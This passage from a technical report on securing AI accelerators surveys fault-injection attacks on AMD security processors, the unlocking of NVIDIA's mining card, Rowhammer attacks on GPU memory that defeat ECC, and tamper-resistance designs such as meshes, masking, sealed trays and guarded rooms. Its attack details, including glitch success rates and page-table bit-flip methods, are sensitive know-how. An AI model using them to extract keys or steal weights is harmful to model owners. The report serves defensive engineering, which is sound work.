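| CPU generation | Successes in the final tests | Success rate | Average wait implied by that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
| Zen 2 | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
| Zen 3 | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits for a success of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. They warn that the successes were unevenly spread over time, so none of these figures is a reliable upper limit. Finding the right settings took longer, but the first success on each CPU came within six hours.

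The researchers extracted the fused secrets from which the CPU's endorsement keys, AMD's equivalent of an identity key, are derived. As proof, they signed the title of their paper, and anyone can verify the signatures with public keys from AMD's server. An attacker with such a key can forge attestation reports, as in TEE.fail, and can get the key from a CPU bought for that purpose. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about the attack.

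AMD had tried to limit such damage by tying the newer endorsement keys to firmware versions. The chip starts from a secret for version 255 and hashes it once for every step down, so firmware at version 10 receives a value hashed 245 times. Nobody can run the hash backwards to get the key for a newer version. But the researchers labelled their own firmware as version 255, received the starting secret and could calculate the key for every version.

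The security processor's firmware cannot read the key that protects AMD's encrypted firmware, and the researchers couldn't read it either. But their code could still tell the hardware to use the key, which let them decrypt the Zen 3 firmware. A vendor's statement that firmware can't read a key therefore doesn't rule out misuse by altered firmware.

Buhren and Krachenfels recommend deriving endorsement keys from a hash of the firmware, so that altered firmware gets a useless key. NVIDIA's attestation signing key already works this way, but the method helps only if altered firmware can't reach the fused secret used to derive that key or the permanent identity key that certifies it. A buyer should ask which code can use the identity key and when during startup the hardware locks it.

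No well-known published result of this kind exists for the security processors in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Buhren and Krachenfels cite a 2018 talk on glitching the Nintendo Switch, a games console with an NVIDIA processor, among earlier attacks on small devices. The lack of a GPU result is weak evidence of safety, because few researchers can afford to risk GPUs that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

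### What the unlocked mining card shows

*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes how to unlock NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a restricted version of the A100 accelerator that NVIDIA sold for mining cryptocurrency. Unlocking the card increases its usable HBM2e from 8 or 10 GB to 64 GB and restores its full computing speed.

This attack exploited an overflow bug rather than an injected fault. NVIDIA had encrypted the test version of some firmware with AES alone, so the zeros that filled unused space showed up as a repeating pattern. The pattern helped reveal an easily guessed test key, and the decrypted code contained the bug.

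Krohn concluded that the restrictions came from the card's firmware, not from fuses or defects on the GPU die, so the talk is also not evidence that anyone can defeat NVIDIA's fuses. The published summary doesn't claim that anyone extracted an identity key or a production signing key.

A bug in an accelerator's firmware can let an attacker bypass the locks that firmware enforces. Locks on debug access and test ports should therefore be set in fuses that the hardware reads directly, and a finished chip should refuse test firmware. The hardware should also read those fuses more than once, because a fault could corrupt a single reading.

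### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Reading a DRAM row drains a little charge from the rows beside it. Memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours. Attackers get around this by also opening decoy rows, so that the chip fails to protect the rows they are targeting.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers at the University of Toronto produced eight bit flips in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000 workstation card and used such flips to make machine-learning models less accurate. Attacks published in 2026 targeted page tables instead. A flip can make an entry in the attacker's own page table point to another page table, which the attacker can then rewrite to reach all of the GPU's memory.

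*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan) used this method to reach the host's memory as well. Both attacks required the host's IOMMU, which limits the host memory a device can reach, to be off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took full control of the host with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver trusts. It also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory.

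The main defence was the card's error correction (ECC), which NVIDIA recommended. It stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) opened the target rows more often than the decoys and caused so many bit flips that some 16-byte pieces had two or three.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Does ECC stop it? |
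|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Less accurate models | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on | No |

The flips-per-gigabyte figures are extrapolations from a few memory banks, and cards differ widely. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, GeForge caused a total of 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000. The most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, an RTX A5000, had about 378,000 flips per GB.

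With ECC on, Lin and colleagues found 94 double-bit errors and one triple-bit error in four banks of the A6000. The ECC handled the triple-bit error as a single-bit one and flipped a fourth bit, and the program continued. It detected the double-bit errors, but programs could use the corrupted data for the roughly 10 milliseconds the driver took to stop the GPU. Of the 94 double-bit errors, 26 were in places useful for an attack. It took four days to find a usable error without triggering an alarm and under two minutes to carry out the attack.

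Lin and colleagues demonstrated the attack on ECC only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as a result on four cards. They rented the others from a cloud provider that did not let them turn on ECC. Exploiting a double error to control the host also required the IOMMU to be off. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026.

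An attacker can also stop the GPU. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one required a reset. Within 18 hours, one bank had its ninth such error, and the card met NVIDIA's conditions for a warranty return. Returning an AI accelerator could create a physical security problem, because it would leave the building with its identity key still in its fuses.

Rowhammer requires running a program on the GPU, so customers who can only send prompts to a model are unlikely to carry it out. Other tenants on a shared GPU or an intruder with an ordinary account on the server could.

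### Whether HBM is vulnerable

So far, every published Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU has been on GDDR6. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and Lin and colleagues found none in 1 GB of an A30's HBM2 or on several newer GDDR6 cards. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards in another study were vulnerable, while cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 resisted the attack.

HBM cells are vulnerable, however. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports bit flips in tests on six HBM2 chips. The chips were on FPGA boards, which give researchers much more direct control over memory commands than a GPU does. Vulnerability varied greatly between chips and between channels of the same chip. One newer chip had an undocumented defence that tracked how often each row was opened.

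The attacks on the A100 and A30 may therefore have failed because of the GPUs' defences, or because the attack patterns did not suit them. Lin and colleagues caused up to 2,602 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer on the same type of GDDR6 card by improving only the pattern, so an early failure on HBM is weak evidence that HBM resists these attacks. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues write that NVIDIA's notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

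HBM4 adds directed refresh management, in which the memory controller sends the DRAM the address of a suspicious row and the DRAM refreshes its neighbours. The DRAM finds the neighbours because the controller can track which rows it has opened but does not always have their physical layout. The protection depends on how the controller chooses rows and how often it sends the command. A specification should set both, and require tests on stacks from every memory supplier.

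### A flipped bit in an encrypted block

The effect of flipping a ciphertext bit depends on the encryption mode. For example, four neighbouring 8-bit weights, 58, 7, 81 and −60, are 3A 07 51 C4 in hexadecimal. Counter mode XORs them with a pad, and if the pad is 9E 42 B8 1D, the ciphertext is A4 45 E9 D9. Flipping the top bit of the second byte changes 45 to C5, which decrypts to C5 ⊕ 42 = 87, so the weight changes from 7 to −121.

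| Protection | The four weights after the flip | Other weights in the 64-byte block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58, −121, 81, −60 | Unchanged |
| Counter mode | 58, −121, 81, −60 | Unchanged |
| XTS | Unpredictable, for example −31, 92, −112, 43 | Twelve more scrambled, 48 unchanged |
| Either mode with a MAC | The GPU rejects the block | Also rejected |

Counter mode therefore protects page tables against flips no better than leaving memory unencrypted. XTS makes a flip there nearly useless to the attacker. In the format the GPUBreach paper describes, 46 bits of an entry hold the page number, and only about one random 46-bit number in a million would fall inside Rubin's 288 GB. An attacker can still corrupt data or crash programs under XTS.

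Either mode may also make flips harder to cause. In the GPUThor tests, more than half of the flips came from filling the target rows with ones and the neighbouring rows with zeros. Encryption turns both into random-looking bits, so the attacker can no longer control what the cells hold. Nobody appears to have measured how many flips this prevents.

An 8-byte MAC will almost certainly catch an altered block, no matter how many bits flipped. But the GPU has to act on the failed check before any core uses the data, or it will repeat the 10-millisecond mistake. A MAC also can't prevent an attacker who can flip bits from repeatedly forcing the GPU to stop.

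### Hardening the root of trust

A safer boot check represents pass and fail as two long codes that differ in every bit, and treats any other value as an attack. It also repeats the check. If a glitch defeats one check 0.129% of the time, as on Zen 3, defeating two independent checks would take about 600,000 attempts on average, or about three weeks at the pace of the AMD attack, and defeating three would take 46 years. Real checks are less independent than this, because one long disturbance may cover two of them, and an attacker who learns the timing can glitch each in turn.

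Random delays make glitches harder to time. On the three AMD chips, the final attacks aimed at windows 50 to 250 nanoseconds wide. If the chip started its check after a random delay of up to 25 microseconds, a glitch at a fixed time would hit the window 100 to 500 times less often. The wait for a successful glitch on Zen 3 would rise from 41 minutes to about two weeks, unless the attacker could detect the start of the check from the chip's power use.

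The chip can also keep a permanent count of failed startups and lock itself after a limit. With a limit of 100, an attacker with the Zen 3 success rate would have a 12% chance of success on each chip and a 72% chance on at least one of ten. A low limit also risks locking GPUs that fail to start for reasons other than an attack.

A voltage monitor is meant to detect the glitch itself. Buhren and Krachenfels point to an NVIDIA patent application in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage and raise an alarm. They consider it promising but warn that some glitches might escape a given detector. The patent application doesn't show that any GPU contains the circuit. They argue that encrypting commands to the voltage regulator would not help, because an attacker can replace the regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would still leave the chip exposed to electromagnetic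 pulses. Clock monitors can also miss attacks, as they did with the cold and low-voltage attacks described earlier.

Evaluators can begin before the chip exists by simulating the boot code with each instruction skipped or corrupted in turn. On real chips, they vary the timing, strength and position of the disturbance over many thousands of attempts. Ideally the vendor provides chips with individual defences switched off, so evaluators can see what each defence contributes. Smart-card laboratories rate a successful attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it took.

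A laboratory needs many attempts to show that a chip resists fault injection. Across all tests on the Zen 3 chip, 170 of 486,695 attempts succeeded, or 0.035%. At that rate, a laboratory that stopped after 1,000 attempts would have about a 70% chance of seeing no successes. If 100,000 attempts all failed, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the success rate at those settings was below 0.003%. At AMD's pace, 100,000 attempts take less than four days, so a buyer can reasonably ask for that many with each method against each boot check.

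## Adding tamper protection to a chip the size of a GPU

Smartcard makers have decades of experience protecting chips that an attacker can buy, open and study at leisure. Hardware security modules, the plug-in cards and boxes that hold banks' master keys, solve the same problem with more space and money. Accelerator designers can borrow from both, but some of these defences do not scale to a large GPU package. A smartcard chip covers a few square millimetres and draws milliwatts, whereas a Rubin package combines about 1,600 mm² of GPU silicon with eight HBM stacks and sheds up to 2.3 kW through a cold plate.

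### How small chips defend themselves

Security chips combine several defences, because each one stops only some attacks.

- Wire mesh: fine wires cover the circuit, and the chip keeps sending signals through them. If a probe or an ion beam cuts a wire or joins two, the signals change and the chip stops.
- Sensors: small circuits detect light, extreme temperatures, and a supply voltage or clock outside its normal range.
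- Masked logic: the chip splits each secret into random parts and computes on the parts separately, so no single signal depends on the secret.
- Dual-rail logic: two wires carry each bit, and exactly one of them switches in every cycle, so a 0 and a 1 draw the same power.
- Redundant computation: the chip repeats a calculation, or runs it on two processors in step, and stops if the results differ.
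- Encrypted internal buses: data travels between the processor and its memories as ciphertext.

Masking adds the most circuitry. *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order* (Gross, Mangard and Korak, 2016) describes a masked AND gate. Suppose x and y are both 1. The chip holds x as the random parts 0 and 1, and y as 1 and 0, since each pair XORs to 1. To compute x AND y without recombining either secret, the gate multiplies each part of x by each part of y, which gives 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then combines these results with a fresh random bit to form two new parts, such as 1 and 0, which again XOR to 1. The masked version replaces one AND gate with four AND gates, four XOR gates, two registers and a supply of random bits.

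Hardware security modules wrap a whole circuit board in a sheet of fine conductors, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the module has no power. If someone cuts the sheet, the module erases its keys. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels, and Petrie and Aarne found only four products at the highest, from IBM and Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these products, but they mention that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. The best-known attack on IBM's older modules, which Cambridge researchers published in 2001, used a flaw in the software commands and left the enclosure intact.

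Physical attacks have also succeeded against certified chips. In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed at the Black Hat security conference that he had got past the mesh of an Infineon chip from a certified family and read data from it while it ran, after about six months of work. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible and that few people had the skill. That scarcity may reassure a bank, but the OC5 attacker has about 1,000 skilled people and years to work.

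### Heat and false alarms

GPU dies are mounted face down, so an attacker with a laser or ion beam works from the back, where the cold plate is. A tamper mesh in the upper wiring layers, where smartcards usually have it, would leave the back exposed. On a GPU, the mesh therefore has to cover the side that is also used for cooling.

Petrie and Aarne point out that a barrier between the chip and the cold plate must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the GPU dies give off 2,000 W, each square millimetre has to carry 1.25 W. A plastic film 0.05 mm thick, like those in flexible circuits, would make the dies roughly 300 °C hotter, whereas it would warm a smartcard by about 1 °C. An equally thick silicon sheet with the mesh printed on it would add less than 1 °C, though the extra joint between sheet and chip would probably add several more. A mesh behind a GPU is therefore possible, but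 the GPU maker has to design it together with the cooling.

Sensors are small enough to put anywhere on the die, but setting their limits is harder. At 0.7 V, a GPU drawing 2.3 kW takes about 3,300 amperes, and that current swings as work starts and stops. A voltage limit loose enough to tolerate the resulting voltage swings may also miss a brief glitch. The root of trust can have its own small supply with much tighter limits. A temperature limit is easier to set because a GPU in service never gets near freezing, so a strict lower limit would catch much of the chilling described earlier. Light sensors may miss the infrared that laser probing uses.

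The number of false alarms grows with the number of GPUs. Suppose each of 40,000 GPUs has 100 sensors, and each sensor raises one false alarm in 1,000 years. The operator would see 4,000 false alarms a year, or about 11 a day. If every alarm permanently disabled a GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars, staff would soon turn the sensors off. A single alarm should instead erase the memory keys and restart the GPU. The GPU should lock permanently only if the mesh is broken or more than one independent sensor raises an alarm.

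### Defences built into the logic

Masking the compute cores would hide the weights while the GPU multiplies them, which encryption cannot do. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) tested this on an FPGA, where a masked neural-network engine needed 5.4 times the logic and 6.8 times the registers. An earlier engine, *MaskedNet* (2019), took 7,248 clock cycles for each inference instead of 3,192. Rubin's dies have no room to grow, so five times the logic per operation would cut speed to about a fifth, and AI companies are unlikely to buy five times as many GPUs for the same work.

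Dual-rail logic adds about as much overhead. The best-known comparison on real silicon is a 180 nm AES chip from the University of California, Los Angeles, in the mid-2000s. The dual-rail version took about three times the area and nearly four times the power of the ordinary version, and had about a quarter of its top speed. A whole GPU built this way would draw around 9 kW.

Repeating each calculation to detect injected errors doubles the work, which is practical for a small security processor but not for the compute cores. Matrix multiplication can be checked with less work. The chip adds a row of column sums to the bottom of the first matrix, then tests whether the last row of the product matches the sum of the rows above it. This catches many injected errors but does not stop a probe from reading data. Encrypting the buses between caches and cores would take too much power, because they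 carry several times as much data as HBM. If they carried five times as much, the encryption engines would draw 200 to 550 W.

| Defence | Root of trust | Memory AES engines | Compute cores and caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire mesh | Yes, on both sides | Yes, on both sides | Only as part of the cooling design |
| Voltage and clock sensors | Tight limits | Fairly tight limits on a separate supply | Loose limits |
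| Temperature sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Masked logic | Yes | Possible, at a high cost in power | No |
| Dual-rail logic | Yes | Too slow | No |
| Redundant computation | Yes | A MAC catches most errors | Checksums only |
| Encrypted internal buses | Yes | For keys only | No |
| Key erasure after a breach | Yes | Yes | Plaintext needs separate clearing |

### Masking every AES engine or only the key handling

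The memory AES engines are the hardest part to protect because they are too exposed to leave unprotected, and they are large enough that protection adds noticeable area and power. The earlier estimate for 20 TB/s was 6 to 7 mm² of silicon and 40 to 110 W without masking.

Published overheads for masked AES vary widely. *RS-Mask* (2019), which resists both power measurement and faults, took 3.5 times the area of unprotected AES and twice that of ordinary masking, implying about 1.75 times for ordinary masking. *MEAS* (Unterluggauer, Werner and Mangard, 2018) reports overhead factors of four to a few hundred for protected ciphers. *MaskedHLS* (2024) reports factors of 33 to 56 for the S-box, the table look-up in each AES round. Software generated that circuit from C code and added many registers, so it is a poor guide to what a GPU maker would build by hand.

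Multiplying the area by 1.75 to 4 gives 10 to 28 mm² and, if power grows with area, 70 to 440 W. That is under 2% of the area of the two dies and up to 19% of the GPU's power limit. Across the 100 MW data centre used earlier, power use would rise by 1 to 13 MW.

Masking also needs random numbers. The design by Gross and colleagues uses 18 random bits for each S-box calculation. AES-256 needs 224 of these calculations per 16-byte block, so the engines would need 31 random bits for every bit of data, or about 630 TB/s. *Guarding the First Order* (2023) shows how to reuse randomness so that the circuit needs no fresh supply, but it covers only first-order masking, which splits each secret into two parts and fails against an attacker who can combine two leaks. In the design by Gross and colleagues, using three parts instead of two raises the randomness to 54 bits per S-box calculation and the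 size of the complete AES core from 6,000 to 10,000 gates. According to Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), recent designs still need substantial randomness and area at higher levels of protection.

The alternative is to mask only the circuits that create and store keys, and to change keys so often that the ordinary AES engines reveal little about any one key. Rambus' *leakage resistant encryption and decryption* (2011) explains why frequent changes help. If a 256-bit key encrypts 2⁴⁰ blocks, each operation must leak far less than 2⁻³² of a bit, which is hard to achieve and harder to test. One of Rubin's memory channels transfers that many blocks in under four minutes.

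*High Speed ASIC Implementations of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography*, by Schilling, Unterluggauer and colleagues, describes a 65 nm chip built on this principle. A masked multiplier combines the permanent key with a number used only once to produce a fresh key. Unmasked AES circuits then encrypt two fixed values with that key. One result is the pad for 16 bytes of data, and the other is the next key, so the AES circuits never use a key on more than two inputs. The multiplier takes up 5.5% of the chip's 349,000-gate cryptographic unit, and the AES circuits 63%.

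On Rubin, this scheme would double the AES work. With a fresh starting key for every 64-byte block, the GPU would also need about 7,500 copies of the multiplier. A less demanding version would derive one key per 4 KB page and keep the ordinary encryption. Each key would then be used on 256 inputs.

| Design | Area | Power at 20 TB/s | What one memory key encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 6–7 mm² | 40–110 W | Everything in its channel |
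| Masked key handling, one key per page | About 0.1 mm² more | Barely more | 256 different inputs |
| Masked key handling, new key for every 16 bytes | 16–18 mm² | 100–290 W | Two inputs |
| Every engine masked, first order | 10–28 mm² | 70–440 W | Everything in its channel |

At GPU speeds, changing keys every 16 bytes adds about as much overhead as masking every engine. Using one key per page adds almost none, but nobody has shown that it is safe. Unterluggauer and colleagues consider one or two inputs per key safe, and a page key would encrypt 256. An attacker can also average out noise by measuring the same operation repeatedly, and a GPU at full speed reads its whole memory about 250,000 times an hour. Replacing the weights key every minute would limit the attacker to about 4,000 reads under each key, and re-encrypting the memory would take 0.05% of the GPU's time.

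Changing keys leaves two weaknesses. Schilling and colleagues warn that when a device decrypts the same stored data many times, an attacker can alter the ciphertext and learn from measuring each decryption. The GPU therefore has to check a MAC before it decrypts. In their chip, adding this check cut throughput from 7.49 to 2.95 Gbit/s. Unterluggauer and colleagues found that changing keys protects the keys better than the data. When a program changes part of a block, it re-encrypts the rest, and the repetition can reveal the unchanged part. Weights don't have this problem during inference because they aren't rewritten.

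A reasonable specification would mask the root of trust and the key circuits, use page keys, and replace those keys often. Masking every engine makes sense only if the owner expects someone to measure the running GPU undisturbed for a long time. That person could also measure the unmasked compute cores, though the earlier evidence suggests that collecting a whole model from them is much harder than recovering a key. A barrier that keeps instruments away protects both the engines and the cores.

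### Die, package, tray or room

A barrier can go around the die, the package, a board or tray of several GPUs, or the whole room.

| | Die | Package | Board or tray | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it encloses | GPU logic and keys | GPU dies and HBM | GPUs, CPUs, memory modules and their connectors | Racks and cables |
| Response to a breach | Nanoseconds | Milliseconds | Milliseconds | Minutes, when guards arrive |
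| Cooling | Mesh under the cold plate | Mesh under or around the cold plate | Coolant has to cross the barrier | Unaffected |
| Repair | Replace the GPU | Replace the GPU | Open and reseal, or discard | Normal, with an escort |
| Stolen GPU | Still protected | Still protected | Protected if the thief has to break the enclosure | Unprotected |
| Tampering before delivery | Protected from manufacture | Protected from assembly | Protected once sealed | Unprotected |
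| Works with existing GPUs | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The smallest barrier, which covers only the die, has the least surface to defend, and an attacker needs something like an ion beam to get through it. Petrie and Aarne would still put a larger enclosure around it to make it harder to bring such tools close. A die barrier is enough only if the data in HBM is encrypted.

Barriers built into the die or package would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a new hardware feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development to replace older chips in frontier AI work, which is the sum of the design and replacement times given earlier. If a manufacturer began in October 2026, the replacement would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034, while the task force behind the SL5 draft wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. However, the estimate covers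 the whole industry, and a company that needs hardened GPUs only for its most sensitive models could buy the first ones produced, one to four years after work starts.

### Sealing a tray

A tray-sized enclosure can go around existing GPUs. It would also enclose the CPU memory modules, where the published attacks on server memory began.

The enclosure needs a way to sense a breach. Petrie and Aarne describe conductors in its walls whose resistance or capacitance changes when someone cuts them. Another method sends radio waves around the inside and checks whether the pattern has changed, though researchers had tested their prototype only with metal probes. A third derives a key from the wall's electrical properties using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number. Cutting the wall changes the number, which destroys the key even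 without a battery. But reading a PUF can take seconds, and the key sits in registers like any other key while the GPU runs, so the wall also needs live sensors.

Heat has to get out through the same wall. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's B200 gave off up to 1,200 W. Rubin gives off nearly twice that, and a tray of four Rubin GPUs gives off up to 9.2 kW. Water that warms by 10 °C has to flow at about 13 litres a minute to carry that heat away, which requires pipes wide enough to admit a thin tool. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, they suggest a similar layer in the pipe, or a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to outside water at the wall. The closed loop leaves no opening, but nobody could service its pump without breaking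 the seal.

The need for repairs limits how large a sealed enclosure can be. If 3% of GPUs fail each year, a sealed tray of four has an 11% chance of at least one failure within a year, and a sealed rack of 72 has an 89% chance. Petrie and Aarne propose building in spare GPUs so that the enclosure can stay shut. At that failure rate, a rack would lose about eight GPUs in four years, so the spares would add noticeably to the cost. As a rough guess, they consider a 1–2% increase in total cost acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with strong support from top leadership.

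How an enclosure should respond to a breach depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne designed theirs mainly for governments that want to verify or limit how others use AI chips, so a breach may have to destroy the GPU. Their options include a burst of high voltage, millions of one-time switches that disable the circuit, and a reactive powder that burns the chip. To protect weights, the enclosure only has to erase the keys and data and make sure the owner finds out about the breach. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that staff investigate when one stops. The key service could also refuse keys to any GPU whose signal has stopped.

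### What a seal adds

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it but does nothing to stop them. It can be as simple as numbered seals and cameras, with no battery that could fail and no false alarms that could disable a GPU. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could be finished within one to three years.

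Tamper evidence also helps when tamper response fails. Tamper response works only if its sensors have power and detect the attack, and if an attacker defeats them, the GPU appears normal. An owner who finds a broken seal still knows to revoke that GPU's identity, investigate the staff and check the neighbouring machines. The risk of leaving evidence may deter a state that needs its operation to stay secret.

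Seals work much better against large tampering operations than against small ones. If someone has tampered with 100 of an operator's 40,000 GPUs, inspectors who check 1,000 at random have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. If the attacker tampered with a single GPU, the chance is 2.5%. Petrie and Aarne can rely on sampling because a government cheating on a treaty has to alter many accelerators. A thief may need only one identity key, so an owner protecting weights has to inspect every GPU, and often. An inspection may also come too late, since nobody can take back stolen weights.

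Seals can also fail. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that Cold War-era seals were broken. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Enclosure Hardening*, part of a public catalogue of defences, recommends keeping an equipment inventory and maintenance records. Without them, an inspector cannot tell whether a technician or an intruder broke a seal.

### Guarding the room

Thiergart and colleagues base their rooms on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for places that handle its most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Each entrance has two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Motion sensors cover the interior, all equipment is wired, and any wireless parts are disabled or removed.

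The draft also addresses emissions. Filtered power lines keep an outsider from analysing the supply, and the shielded racks mentioned earlier must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The shielding should defeat an antenna outside the rack, such as the one in the RTX 4090 test, but it doesn't affect a probe inside.

Guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes if the site leaves protected material in the open, or within 15 if it locks the material in approved containers. An attacker can fit a DDRop board to a server in minutes, so the guards' response is too slow to save a key. The room's security therefore depends on keeping intruders out and on the people already inside.

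### Whether guards make a hardened die unnecessary

One argument for relying on guards and enclosures is that reading a key with a laser or an ion beam takes undisturbed access to a GPU and a machine that nobody can carry past two cleared colleagues. A guarded room protects every GPU in it, whatever its design, and a company can build one without waiting for a new chip. Guarding the room doesn't slow the GPUs or make them use more power. Hardened enclosures may not stop a state, since Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-states can probably defeat the best ones available. On this view, an owner benefits more from hiring two extra guards than from a mesh that will take years to become available.

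Insiders weaken this argument, because guards and technicians have the best access. Thiergart and colleagues require two people for sensitive operations, background interviews, and new checks every 13 months for staff with the highest access. They concede that private companies can't vet people the way governments can, and may need government help. Two-person rules make theft harder, but two people can still collude. In a rented data centre, or one in a country whose government wants the model, the guards may take orders from the attacker.

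The room also doesn't protect against tampering that happened before the GPU was installed there. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask chip makers to use anti-tamper methods from design onwards, and buyers to test a sample of accelerators before acceptance, in addition to the component inspections mentioned earlier. A hardened die makes earlier tampering more difficult, because anyone who receives the chip after manufacture has to get past its mesh and sensors, but it gives little protection against someone who changes the design itself.

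GPUs also leave the data center through theft, retirement and warranty returns, with identity keys still in their fuses. The owner can revoke the keys of GPUs known to be gone, but won't know to revoke the key of one that an insider takes and returns between inventory checks.

These objections justify hardening a small part of the die. The root of trust and the key circuits take up a tiny share of the silicon, so adding a mesh, tightly set sensors and masked logic there barely slows the chip. Protecting the compute cores the same way would cost more than any buyer would pay, so they depend on the tray and the room for protection. Thiergart and colleagues ask for both guarded rooms and tamper protection on the accelerator, but leave the choice of mechanism to each company's risk assessment. A company can start on the room and the seals now, but it has to put the mesh and the masked key circuits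 into the contract before the chip maker finishes the design.
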